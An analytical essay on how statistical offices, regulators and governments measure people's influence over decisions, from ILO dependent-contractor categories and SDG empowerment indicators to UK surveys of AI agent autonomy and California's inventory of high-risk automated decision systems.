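Labour force surveys record a worker's "status in employment", which has mostly meant whether the person is an employee or self-employed. The 1993 standard, set by the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, classifies workers by the economic risk they bear and their authority over the business and other workers. *Issues to be addressed in the revision of the International Classification* (Hunter, 2015), a discussion paper for the ILO, describes people for whom these two criteria conflict. The owner of a small incorporated building firm may draw a salary like an employee but hire and fire like an employer. A contractor with one client may have the tax arrangements of a business but little control over the work. Countries could classify both as either employees or self-employed, which made their figures hard to compare.

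The conference replaced the standard in October 2018. The new classification has ten detailed categories, which an office can group by risk or by authority. Frosch (2019), an ILO statistician, explains that the grouping by authority separates *independent workers* from *dependent workers*. Independent workers control how the work is organised, make the most important decisions about the business, and don't rely on another business for customers, raw materials or equipment. Dependent workers lack complete authority over the business they work for. They include employees, relatives who help in a family business, and a new category, the *dependent contractor*. A dependent contractor has a commercial agreement with another business but depends on it to organise the work or to reach customers. Dependent contractors are therefore grouped with employees when the classification is by authority, but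 with other people who work for profit when it is by risk.

In this classification, "authority" means control over the business a person works in. The salaried head of a bank who owns no controlling stake is an employee, and therefore a dependent worker, while a man who sells fruit from his own cart is independent. The classification doesn't show how many decisions people make or how much those decisions matter.

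### "Disguised employment" and the neutral name

In *The challenges of analysing Non-Standard Employment*, Frosch describes a hairdresser who rents a chair in a salon. The salon's owner may set the prices and opening hours, choose the products, and assign the clients, but the hairdresser pays their own tax and social insurance. An Uber driver decides when to work, but Uber controls the fare and access to passengers. The classification is the same whether a manager or software sets the fare, because the driver depends on the company either way.

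Policy papers had two older names for such arrangements. "Disguised employment" means a job that is employment in all but name, so that the employer escapes an employer's duties. "Dependent self-employment" means a business that relies on a single or dominant client. Frosch concedes that the same hairdresser could fit both descriptions. The word "disguised" suggests deliberate concealment, and some writers make that accusation directly. Williams and Lapeyre, in *Dependent self-employment trends, challenges and policy responses in the EU*, describe a concern that employers falsely classify employees as self-employed to avoid minimum wages, limits on working time and employment taxes. A labour inspector might prove this by reading the contract and questioning the firm, but an interviewer can't establish the employer's motive in a few minutes with the worker.

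Hunter preferred "dependent contractors" because dependence on one client sets these workers apart, and because "we do not wish to pre-judge" whether they should still count as self-employed. The new term was neutral, but Hunter chose it to keep that classification open and did not report that any office had found the older terms improper. The term also changed who counts, since it includes a hairdresser who likes the arrangement, earns well from it and has not been wronged by anyone.

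The category came in through a routine revision that the conference requested in 2013. *Progress with the Review of the International Classification of Status in Employment* (Hunter, 2017) describes a working group of national agencies, international bodies, trade unions and employers' organisations, followed by regional meetings in Bangkok, Dar es Salaam and Geneva. Campaigners also contributed through *Considerations for Revision of the ICSE-93* (Carré, Negrete and Vanek, 2015), a submission for WIEGO, the network concerned with women in informal employment. Negrete worked at Mexico's statistical institute. Labour lawyers were already arguing about these workers and asking for data. Statistical offices already asked people about their status in employment, so they had to split an existing answer rather than take on a new subject.

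### What happened when statisticians asked

Economically dependent self-employed people proved difficult to separate from independent ones. A 2010 European survey of working conditions asked self-employed people without staff whether they had more than one client, could hire employees if they needed to, and made the most important decisions about their business. It classed anyone who answered no to two of the three as economically dependent, and this group made up 0.9 per cent of all workers in the EU. Hunter reports that when statisticians tested questions for the EU's labour force survey, the one about hiring confused people who were not dependent. Asking whether someone worked on a client's premises did not separate the groups either, because many independent tradespeople have to work there too. Respondents could easily tell whether they had one main client. The only part of the question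 about control that worked was the part about who decides their hours.

Statistics Denmark tested the ILO's questions in its labour force survey in the second quarter of 2017. Cordes and Thorsen (2019), in *Testing dependent contractors in the Danish Labour Force Survey*, looked at about 124,000 self-employed people who had neither staff nor an incorporated company. Of these, 11,300 were dependent contractors under a definition that required a dominant client who also influenced working hours, and 18,900 were under a definition based on somebody else setting the price. Only 2,500 people met both definitions, or 9 per cent of those who met either. The price question mainly identified farmers, who often have no control over what their produce sells for.

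The Danish statisticians also compared people's incomes, expecting that those with less control would be worse off.

| Answer to the survey | Median personal income if yes (kroner a year) | If no |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant client | 261,000 | 232,000 |
| Clients determine working hours | 283,000 | 234,000 |
| Others set the price | 219,000 | 255,000 |
| Little or no influence on the order of tasks | 276,000 | 245,000 |
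| Little or no influence on the content of tasks | 115,000 | 255,000 |

People whose clients set their hours earned more than those who set their own. Cordes and Thorsen suggest this is because a fixed deal with one client can bring a steadier and sometimes higher income, and because someone who could easily find another client is not trapped. But people with little influence over the content of their work earned less than half as much as the rest. Overall, Cordes and Thorsen doubt that dependent contractors are more vulnerable than other people who work for themselves. A rise in dependence therefore often does not mean a rise in hardship.

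Cordes and Thorsen then sorted the whole group by hand, using descriptions of each person's occupation, tasks and clients, and judged 35,600 to be potential dependent contractors. Nearly half of those with little influence over the order of their tasks were in this category. Contrary to the theory, so were 31 per cent of people with great influence over the content of their work, compared with 19 per cent of everyone else in their tables. The hand sorting may partly explain this, since it put many consultants and other professionals in the category, and a consultant can have only one client and still have great influence over the content of the work.

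They conclude that any single criterion would probably include more people who don't belong in the category than people who do. The conference had adopted the category before anyone had shown where its boundary lay. *Independent or Dependent?* tested several definitions on two European surveys and also found that the results for dependent self-employment changed with the definition. Statistical offices are still working on the problem. According to Inapp, an Italian research institute, Italy's statistical office has added the ILO's questions to its survey, and ECLAC's *Analysis of measurement of dependent contractors and the informal economy* lists a Latin American working group for 2024–2025 under the statistical offices of Chile and Mexico. A neutral name helped keep the category open to all the participants, but it didn't settle how to identify the people who belong in it.

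### Having a say in government

Political influence entered official statistics through the UN General Assembly, which in 2017 adopted a list of voluntary indicators for tracking the Sustainable Development Goals. Indicator 16.7.2 is the proportion of people who "believe decision-making is inclusive and responsive". UNDP, the UN's development agency, pointed out that such abstract wording had to be broken down into specific survey questions.

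UN Statistics Division's *SDG indicator metadata* (2023) uses two questions from the European Social Survey, an academic project. The first asks how far the country's political system lets "people like you" have a say in what the government does. The second asks how far it lets them "have an influence on politics". The possible answers are "not at all", "very little", "some", "a lot" and "a great deal". The metadata tells statistical offices to count the last three as positive, leave out people who don't answer, and average the percentages of positive answers to the two questions.

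In the UN's worked example, 70 per cent of people answer positively about having a say and 54 per cent about having an influence, so the indicator is the average, 62 per cent. These figures count "some" as a positive answer, and 26 per cent of people choose it on each question. If an office counted only "a lot" and "a great deal", the percentages would be 44 and 28, and the indicator would fall to 36 per cent. The indicator also doesn't measure how many people answered both questions positively. That share can be at most 54 per cent, so a headline that 62 per cent find decision-making inclusive *and* responsive would be false.

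The threshold matters just as much in real data. SDG16 Now's *Target 16.7* gives World Values Survey results from 70 countries for the question about having a say: 31 per cent of people said a lot or a great deal, 32 per cent some, and 37 per cent little or none. From these results, an advocate of democracy could report that 63 per cent of people feel they have a say, and a pessimist that 69 per cent feel they have no more than some.

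The UN's instructions deal with several threats to impartiality. Statistical offices should ask the questions at least every two years and avoid election periods, preferably choosing the middle of a term, because governments get more favourable answers soon after taking office. Interviewers must not explain the terms in their own words. Translators need to take care with "having a say", which can also mean being in command. The indicator still measures only what people believe about government. People may feel heard by a government that ignores them. The questions also don't cover decisions that a bank or employer makes about people without giving them a way to appeal.

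In 2015 the UN Statistical Commission set up the Praia Group, led by Cabo Verde's statistical institute, and told it to write a manual to help statistical offices. The consultation draft of the group's *Handbook on Governance Statistics* divides governance into eight dimensions, including participation, responsiveness, trust and "absence of corruption". For each it reviews existing surveys and recommends indicators, and it rates the methods for measuring political responsiveness as among the more advanced. It also states that the recommended indicators create no reporting obligation. The draft openly names human rights as the "normative framework" for the whole field.

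Indicator 16.7.2 still had no globally comparable official dataset by March 2023. Many countries had asked about political influence, but with different wording and answer scales. Moldova's national reporting page follows the two-question method. Statistics Canada instead reports the share of people with high confidence in selected government institutions, and labels it a proxy. Confidence is a poor substitute for influence, since a person can trust a court or a police force without having any say in what it does.

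### Who decides about a woman's health care

Indicator 5.6.1 belongs to the goal on gender equality, which also calls on governments to "empower all women and girls". It is the proportion of women aged 15 to 49 who make their own informed decisions about sex, contraception and reproductive health care. *SDG indicator metadata* (2024), from UNFPA, the UN's population agency, sets out three questions for measuring it. The first is "Who usually makes decisions about health care for yourself?", and the possible answers are the woman herself, her husband or partner, the two jointly, or someone else. The second is a similar question about contraception. The third is whether she can say no to her husband or partner if she doesn't want sex, and the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "depends/not sure".

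A woman counts only if she passes on all three questions. Deciding jointly is a pass for health care and contraception, but answering "depends" is not a pass for sex. Suppose that of 100 women, 80 pass on health care, 85 on contraception and 75 on sex. The indicator could be from 40 to 75 per cent, depending on how many women fail more than one question. Averaging the pass rates, as 16.7.2 does, would give 80 per cent. Someone designing an indicator of influence has to choose between these rules, and the choice can affect the result more than many years of real change.

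The measure is narrower than its title. It covers only women who are married or living with a man as if married, and none of its three questions tests whether a decision is *informed*. The Statistical Office of the Republic of Serbia's *5.6.1 Independent decision making on reproductive health, by type of settlements* (2025) has a plainer title than the UN's, but "independent" fits badly with a definition that accepts joint decisions.

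UNFPA describes a woman who takes no part in choosing contraception as "disempowered" in that respect, but cautions that a woman who decides alone or jointly is not always empowered. This caution is sensible because a woman may decide alone when her husband refuses to take any responsibility. The question therefore identifies people with no influence more reliably than it identifies people with a lot of influence.

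As of early 2022, 64 countries had at least one survey with all three questions, 36 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Although the UN had a mandate for the indicator, most of the data come from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which the US government largely financed through its aid agency, USAID. In February 2025 the US government terminated the programme while many surveys were under way, and the Gates Foundation later provided interim money to finish some of them. Published figures remain valid, and countries repeat these surveys only every three to five years, so the gaps will appear gradually, mostly in poorer countries. UNFPA also accepts data from other household surveys that include all three questions.

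### An index that counts the disempowered

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index classifies individual women as "empowered" or "disempowered". USAID, the International Food Policy Research Institute and a poverty research centre at Oxford University launched it in 2012 to monitor Feed the Future, an American programme against hunger. Interviewers question a woman and usually a man in the same household about five domains: decisions about farming, control of assets and credit, control of income, leadership in the community, and use of time. Each domain has a fifth of the total weight, divided among its indicators.

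A woman counts as disempowered if the indicators she falls short on make up more than 20 per cent of the total weight. A woman who belongs to no community group (10 per cent) and has an excessive workload (10 per cent) is at exactly 20 per cent, so she counts as empowered. If she also has no say over credit (about 7 per cent), she counts as disempowered.

The main part of the index is

score = 1 − (*H* × *A*),

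where *H* is the share of women who are disempowered and *A* is the average share of the indicators on which those women fall short. If 60 per cent of women are disempowered and they fall short on 40 per cent of the indicators on average, the score is 1 − (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.76. If a project reduces the average shortfall to 30 per cent without moving a single woman over the line, the score rises to 0.82. Counting heads alone would have missed this improvement. The full index gives this score a weight of 90 per cent and gives the other 10 per cent to a measure of parity between women and men in the same household. With parity at 0.80, the original figures produce 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.764.

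The index's vocabulary is openly normative, but its threshold is public, so two interviewers who disagree about feminism would classify the same woman the same way. The weights and the cut-off are still judgements. The index also mixes influence with other things, such as workload, and a woman who controls every decision on her farm can still be overworked.

Its main users have been Feed the Future, aid projects and academic researchers. Unlike unemployment, it has not become a regular series at national statistical offices, and the US government dismantled USAID, its main sponsor, in 2025.

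### Whether a mandate removes the need for neutral words

Indicator 5.6.1 had data from 64 countries, even though its parent goal contains the word "empower", its official explanation contains "disempowered", and its questions cover sex. The more neutrally worded 16.7.2 had no comparable official dataset. This suggests that a normative concept doesn't need neutral words when it has a mandate behind it. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Demographic and Health Surveys already included most of the questions for 5.6.1, whereas statistical offices had to find room for the two questions on politics. Governments may also find it easier to ask who decides on contraception than whether people think politicians listen to them.

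The European poverty rate and "decent work" also kept their loaded names once governments had agreed on them. But women's empowerment had unusually broad support. UNFPA traces the indicator to a programme on population and development that 179 governments adopted in 1994. There is no comparable agreement that people should keep a minimum of influence over decisions made with AI. A mandate for that would therefore be harder to obtain, and opponents would examine the name more closely during negotiations.

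Neutral wording did matter in the questionnaires. Even for the indicators with the most openly normative purposes, statistical offices ask who usually decides, or how much say a person has, and never whether somebody has taken a woman's power away. An office can defend such questions to a respondent or a minister, whatever the indicator is called. The quality of employment framework made its concepts neutral as well. The case of dependent contractors shows that neutral concepts can help experts from opposing sides agree on a category, although not on how to measure it.

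The agricultural index is the only one of these measures that began without a mandate for official statistics, and it stayed largely outside them. The long interviews with two people in each household were a handicap, and its vocabulary may have been one too. Its developers and their partners have since produced a much shorter questionnaire for statistical offices, called the Women's Empowerment Metric for National Statistical Systems. They kept the word "empowerment", which suggests that they considered the length of the interview a bigger obstacle than the name.

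## Surveys that ask how much AI decides: UK finance and the OECD

Unlike the farming index and the questions about health care, some surveys were designed with AI in mind. The closest existing count of decisions that organisations hand to AI comes from two British regulators. The Bank of England supervises banks and insurers and guards the stability of the financial system, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat their customers. They surveyed firms about AI in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026, and in the last two they asked how far the AI acts without a person. The OECD, which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, has asked managers about software that directs workers. A British ministry has asked businesses whether anyone checks their AI's output.

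### 2024: counting applications

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) draws on a 2024 survey answered by 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. The regulators asked each firm about its "use cases", or separate applications of AI, such as a fraud detector or a customer chatbot. The median was nine across all firms, 39 for large UK banks and 49 for large international banks, so a few big banks probably supplied much of the total.

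The survey covered fairly ordinary scoring software as well as newer systems. The most common technique, in 32 per cent of use cases, was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees into one prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

Firms reported some automated decision-making in 55 per cent of use cases and fully autonomous decision-making in 2 per cent. An intermediate "semi-autonomous" level covered applications that can make a range of decisions alone but involve a person when a decision is critical or ambiguous.

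It isn't clear what the 24 per cent figure for the semi-autonomous level is a share of. The text gives it as 24 per cent "of those" with some automation, which would be about 13 per cent of all use cases. But the text gives the figures for other levels as shares of all use cases, and the chart's caption refers to a percentage of firms. A share of all use cases seems more likely, since a chart normally uses one base for all its bars. It would be safer to ask the regulators before using the figure as a baseline.

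The published results also don't break down autonomy by importance. Firms rated 62 per cent of their use cases as having low materiality and 16 per cent as having high materiality, based on factors such as the number of customers affected and the possible impact on the firm's solvency. People have given up a good deal more influence if the fully autonomous 2 per cent refuse mortgages than if they mostly sort emails.

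### 2026: counting firms with agents

By 2026 the regulators also wanted to know about AI agents, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal, often by operating other software. The new survey was voluntary and stayed open until 31 July, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026), written for clients of the law firm Burges Salmon. The Bank of England published the results on 26 October in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

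According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a technology news report, 196 firms responded, but 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80 per cent had deployed agents and another 14 per cent planned to within a year. The regulators distinguished four levels of autonomy.

| Autonomy level | What the agent does | Share of the 105 firms |
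|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Helps a person to decide | 80% |
| Action within rules | Carries out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy | Acts, but needs human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | Starts and carries out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a firm can have agents at several levels. The 2 per cent for broad autonomy represents about two firms, so one more or one fewer would have changed the figure by a percentage point.

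It isn't obvious which of the two middle levels leaves staff with more influence. Suppose one bank's agent charges a fee to every customer who pays late, following a rule staff wrote, without asking for approval. Another bank's agent chooses between a letter, a phone call and a payment plan, but needs approval to charge a fee. Staff at the first bank control the rule, while staff at the second can stop an individual fee. We can't tell from the order of the levels which staff have kept more influence, because that depends on which power matters more.

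Firms were much more cautious about what they let agents do than about adopting them. Agents mostly helped with productivity and coding. No more than 9 per cent of firms used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. These figures may be more informative than the autonomy levels, because a payment is the same event at every bank, while "limited" human involvement is open to interpretation.

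The regulators warned against drawing strong conclusions from trends. The share of firms using AI rose from 58 per cent in 2022 to 75 per cent in 2024 and 86 per cent in 2026, but different firms replied each time and the scope of the survey changed. The regulators presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not as a comprehensive assessment.

### Two figures of 2 per cent

The 2 per cent figure for full autonomy in 2024 is a share of applications, while the 2 per cent figure in 2026 is a share of firms, so comparing them cannot show whether full autonomy has spread.

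Suppose that 100 firms have ten AI applications each, and that 20 of the 1,000 applications, or 2 per cent, are fully autonomous. If two firms own all 20, then 2 per cent of firms have a fully autonomous application, but if 20 firms own one each, 20 per cent do. The 2024 figure is compatible with either case.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If firms add 1,000 simple chatbots and ten more autonomous applications, the autonomous share of applications falls from 2 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, even though the number of autonomous applications rises from 20 to 30 and more firms may have one. The share of firms does not reflect how many autonomous applications each firm has. If the two firms in the first version of the example go from ten autonomous applications each to a hundred, the share of firms stays at 2 per cent.

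The surveys also differ in the technology they cover. The 2024 figure is for every kind of AI, whereas the 2026 levels are for agents, so a scoring model that rejects loan applications without human review could count in the first and not in the second. Neither survey counted decisions, and systems can differ greatly in how many they make. A single fraud detector may block thousands of payments a day, while an autonomous agent makes very few decisions. A measure of human influence should ideally count decisions and weight them in some way by how much they matter.

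### Software that manages people

The OECD working paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) defines algorithmic management as the use of software, which may include AI, to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally did. It reports a survey of employers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States.

The OECD groups the practices in the survey into 15 types. Four involve instruction, such as allocating shifts or assigning clients to workers. Seven involve monitoring, including of work speed, location, fatigue, and the content or tone of calls and emails. The remaining four involve evaluation: setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance, and keeping a leaderboard. Most are concrete enough for a manager to answer yes or no without judging whether the practice is good.

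New Stardom's online magazine article *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work* reports that the survey covered more than 6,000 firms, and that 90 per cent of the American firms and 79 per cent of the European ones used such software. The type of software varied a lot. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* reports that tools for evaluating workers were highly prevalent only in the United States.

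These rates are high partly because the definition is broad. A café where the manager rewrites a rota drafted by scheduling software counts as using algorithmic management, and so does a warehouse whose software automatically sanctions slow workers. The phrase "fully or partially" puts both in the same category, so the adoption rate measures how common the tools are, not how much they decide. The British regulators' levels are flawed, but they are meant to separate these cases.

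The managers were mostly positive, and many said the tools improved their decisions and job satisfaction. But *Algorithmic management in the workplace* reports that they also worried about unclear accountability, logic they couldn't easily follow, and inadequate protection of workers' health. British financial firms gave similar answers in 2024. Among firms using or planning to use AI, 46 per cent told the Bank of England and the FCA that they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34 per cent that they understood it completely. Asked who was accountable for AI, 72 per cent named executives, 64 per cent developers and data scientists, and 57 per cent the business areas using it. Most firms named three or more people or bodies. This could mean that responsibilities are carefully divided, or that nobody in particular is accountable for the software's mistakes.

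For an indicator of human influence, the choice of respondents is a bigger limitation than the broad definition. A manager who can track every driver's location may have gained influence while the drivers lost some, and asking only the manager shows one side of that change. The OECD paper did cover consultation. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, notes that 63 per cent of firms said they consulted workers, but that those consulted were mainly managers.

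TUAC used the findings to argue for collective bargaining, which the OECD had recommended that governments promote. The OECD's working paper on the survey also calls it "urgent" to examine gaps in policy. A statistical office could not have added such recommendations to a release.

### Human checking in the British adoption survey

Three days after the financial results, the British government published a survey of businesses in general. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026) covers how deeply businesses use AI, what holds them back and what effects they notice. Interviewers spoke by phone to 3,503 businesses between January and April, and to 50 of them again at greater length. The department's full report, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), has a section on "Human input or oversight" in its chapter on trust and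 safety.

The question dates from the first wave in 2025, when interviewers asked businesses that used AI how much human oversight they applied to its outputs or decisions. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* reports that 84 per cent had at least some human input or checking. The remaining 16 per cent either had none or didn't know. "Some" could describe both a solicitor who rewrites every paragraph and a shopkeeper who glances at the first few product descriptions and posts the rest. Still, a statistical office could adopt the question almost unchanged, because it is short, makes sense in almost any industry, and doesn't imply that checking is a duty the business may have neglected.

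The government classes the survey as "Research and analysis", not as official statistics. In principle it could have been an official statistic, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which commissioned the first wave, had the staff and procedures to produce one. DSIT's *UK business data survey 2026* (2026), which covers how businesses handle data, is an official statistic produced to the Code of Practice for Statistics. The AI survey may have been classed differently only because it was new.

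Its stated purpose might also have raised questions under the Code. DSIT had announced that it wanted to embed AI across the economy, and the 2026 report describes data on adoption as vital to ensuring that the government's AI plan achieves its objectives. Supporting that plan is a legitimate reason for a ministry to commission research, but it is also a policy goal.

### Why these bodies could ask

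A regulator needs to know who or what makes decisions in the firms it supervises. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), a report from the committee that watches for threats to the whole financial system, discusses AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers and sets out how the committee will monitor the risks. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the committee examined what might happen when many AI agents react to similar information or to one another. If agents at ten banks all sell the same bonds in the same minute, the price falls further than if ten traders had hesitated. The number of firms that let agents act alone therefore bears directly on the committee's work, so counting them would easily meet the UN's test of practical utility.

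The regulators also face different incentives from a statistical office, whose head risks criticism for measuring a contested subject. A financial regulator risks more criticism if a crash happens and it never asked about AI. In April 2026 the Bank's deputy governor wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee to reject its description of the Bank's approach to AI as "wait and see", insisting that the Bank was acting proactively (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). On the same day the Bank answered ministers who wanted AI innovation in finance, and regalert.today's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026) summarises its strategy as enabling that innovation safely. Politicians were asking the Bank both to watch AI more closely and to support its use in finance, and a survey served both requests.

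The wording was neutral too. The FCA's summary of the 2024 survey, *AI in UK financial services*, lists "levels of automation" among its contents, a phrase that both enthusiasts and critics could use. Neutral wording presumably helps in a voluntary survey, because a bank's compliance officer will more readily report "conditional autonomy" than a loss of human control, and might not return a form that asked about loss of control.

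Institutional purpose probably explains better than neutral vocabulary why these bodies asked how much AI decides. None of them avoided judgements about AI. The Bank publishes warnings, the OECD asks whether tools are trustworthy, and the ministry puts human oversight in a chapter on trust and safety. Statistical offices had the same neutral vocabulary available, but have mostly used it to measure something else. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) describes an American survey of business use of AI and its effects on production and labour, as well as Eurostat's figures on adoption, but neither shows who decides when AI is used.

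Central bank staff make the same choice when they do economics rather than supervision. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. Their team included economists from the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI and that nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over three years. None of their four main findings concerns delegated decisions. Supervisors needed that information, but economists studying productivity had no particular need for it.

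Neutral wording can still be useful to a statistical office. An office lacks a supervisor's purpose, so it would have to rely more on the wording, on evidence that users want the figures, or on a mandate.

### What voluntary surveys of one sector miss

Two UK surveys show how much an estimate of AI adoption can depend on which firms are included. In early 2025 the ministry's survey found that 21 per cent of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, while the regulators' 2024 survey found around 75 per cent adoption among financial firms. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites both and notes that larger firms are much more likely to adopt AI. The ministry interviewed a representative sample that included many small firms and some estate agents, while banks made up more than half of the regulators' respondents. Both figures may be right for the firms they cover,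 but quoting either as "the share of financial firms using AI" would be misleading.

Missing answers add more uncertainty. In 2026, 84 of the 105 firms that completed the full survey (80 per cent) had agents. The share among all 196 respondents would be 43 per cent if none of the 91 that didn't complete it had agents, and 89 per cent if all of them did. Firms with a lot of AI to describe may well have been keener to fill in a long form about it. These figures also exclude firms that never replied.

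Firms also know that regulators read their answers. The regulators published only anonymised totals, but in 2024 they thanked the surveyed firms' supervisors for their support throughout the process. A bank that tells its supervisor about a broadly autonomous agent can expect a follow-up question. Some firms may therefore have chosen a lower level in borderline cases, and with only two firms at the top level, a handful of such choices would greatly change that count.

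Interviewers for the ministry's survey asked to speak to the person responsible for technology. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research Report* on the first wave acknowledges that this gives no insight into "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without the organisation's approval. Those tools may get the least oversight, because nobody has decided how much they should get.

Finance is also an unusual place to measure delegation, because its firms were automating decisions well before AI agents arrived and they answer to regulators who expect somebody to be accountable. Low AI autonomy in banks is therefore weak evidence about hospitals, councils or delivery companies, which may have less experience with such systems and fewer people checking them. Governments' legal definitions of automated decision systems cover some of those organisations, but no regulator has surveyed all of them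 using the four autonomy levels.

All three surveys also collected their answers from the organisations that use the software. A bank can truthfully report that a loan officer approves every refusal even if its customers have no way to learn why they were refused or to get the decision changed.

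## Government registers of automated decision systems

Counting delegated decisions outside finance requires a term that fits prisons, councils and employers as well as banks. Several governments use "automated decision system", which roughly means software that makes a decision about people or produces output that such a decision relies on. The term is neutral, but most software that officials consult has some effect on their decisions, so governments also have to specify how large the effect must be and which decisions count.

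| Definition | Software's part in the decision | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2017 law on city agencies | "make or assist in making decisions" | Any |
| New Zealand, 2018 review of agencies | "result in or materially inform" a decision | Those with a significant impact on individuals or groups |
| New York City, 2021 law on hiring | "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision making | Screening for jobs and promotions |
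| California, 2023 law on state agencies | "assist or replace" human discretionary decisions | Those with "a legal or similarly significant effect" |

The first definition, quoted in *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019), is the broadest. All four definitions either include or exclude a system, whereas the British financial regulators graded agents on four levels of autonomy.

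### New Zealand: a statistical office asks

New Zealand's statistical office has already done something close to what the AI researchers want. In May 2018 Stats NZ's *Review of Government Algorithms*, a paper for ministers, proposed that they commission the Government Chief Data Steward, who is also the head of Stats NZ, to assess how core agencies used algorithms. The resulting review had ministers' authority and was also a commitment in the country's open government plan. It produced a report on agencies' practice rather than a statistical series.

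Stats NZ published its *Algorithm Assessment Report* on 25 October 2018. The review covered 14 agencies' "operational algorithms", how the agencies had developed them and what safeguards they had (Open Government Partnership New Zealand, *National Action Plan 2018-2020*). According to Stats NZ's official summary (2018), people "review and decide on almost all significant decisions" in government agencies.

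That finding is reassuring, but it depends heavily on what counts as "significant". Suppose an agency's software approves 95 of every 100 claims and sends the five difficult ones to staff. If the agency considers only those five significant, people make all its significant decisions, however many claims the software approves. The finding also relies on the agencies' own reports. Scoop's *Stock-take of AI in government a great start* reported that academics liked the exercise but noted that its principles were not enforceable and that agencies' standards were inconsistent.

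In July 2020 Stats NZ followed the review with the Algorithm Charter, which agencies could choose to sign. Signatories promise to retain human oversight by naming a contact for public inquiries, giving people a way to challenge or appeal decisions, and explaining the role of humans in them. An agency can keep all three promises without counting its automated decisions. In *Guidance must acknowledge different requirements across different use cases*, johnielb reports that the government carried out a second stocktake in 2024. The two stocktakes, six years apart, show that a statistical office can ask about the subject if ministers want it to, but they are not a regular indicator.

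### California: from none to eight

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) requires the state's technology department to compile an inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems" every year. For the first edition, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies responded, and none reported a high-risk system.

The answer surprised people who knew which systems the agencies used. Both the corrections department and the employment department had answered the survey. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, pointed out that the corrections department scored most prisoners with software that includes COMPAS, a risk and needs assessment. In the last days of 2020, the employment department paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after software gave them fraud scores, and about 600,000 of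 those claims later proved legitimate.

To meet the legal definition, a system must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and give a "simplified output" such as a score or recommendation. It must also "assist or replace" human discretionary decision making and materially affect people. To be high-risk, it must assist or replace human discretion in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including those about access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

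On a plain reading, COMPAS meets every part of the definition. A lawyer who wanted to answer no would probably start with the word "assist" and argue that a counsellor who is free to ignore a score makes the decision alone. The lawyer could argue that a fraud score only prompts a request for documents and so has no legal effect. The agencies may have reasoned this way, but they left no record of it. Two researchers requested the underlying data and received a spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency, as they recount in their CalMatters commentary, *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use* (2026).

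No central official was in a position to dispute the agencies' reports. California's chief technology officer told CalMatters that interpreting the law was up to the agencies and that he knew only what they reported. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives three examples of systems to report, including one that recommends approving or denying benefits, but it tells agencies to ask their own lawyers for help interpreting the law.

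In June 2026 the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six systems in use, one in development and one that its owner had abandoned. Four of the 182 agencies surveyed had reported them. The corrections department listed COMPAS and two other tools, and the employment department listed its fraud detector. The other two systems in use monitor university students' exams for cheating and flag essays that AI may have written. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, so the rise from zero systems in the previous round to six reflects better reporting, and treating it as a trend would wrongly suggest that California had just begun to automate.

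The technology department attributed the longer list to closer questioning of agencies. Its account of the method only partly supports this, because it interviewed agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. The department could use such interviews to remove entries but not to find ones that agencies had left out. Six agencies withdrew seven systems after reassessing their answers. Press coverage of the first round may have done more to lengthen the list.

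Most of the withdrawals look correct. One system was a cybersecurity tool, and another had its automated features switched off. But the agencies' reasons show how the threshold for listing a system can shift. Caltrans, the transport department, wrote that its traffic software did not "substantially assist" human decisions, although the Californian law doesn't use the word "substantially". The technology department also asked whether an output led to an immediate decision or fed into a "more comprehensive review process". A score still assists a panel that considers it alongside ten other documents. The health care access agency withdrew a funding portal partly because the portal determined eligibility without machine learning, statistics or AI. But applicants may have no more chance of changing a refusal based on a fixed rule than one based on a statistical model.

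The descriptions of individual systems are more useful for measuring human influence than the total, which counts each system once. Parole agents can depart from the sanction their software recommends if they record a reason. Managers monitor how often this happens, but the inventory doesn't give the rate. The corrections department also uses an automated score from 1 to 5 to predict whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release, and it bars people with a 5 from its community re-entry programmes. The department cannot change the score, so anyone who wants to appeal must go to the county that reported the criminal record.

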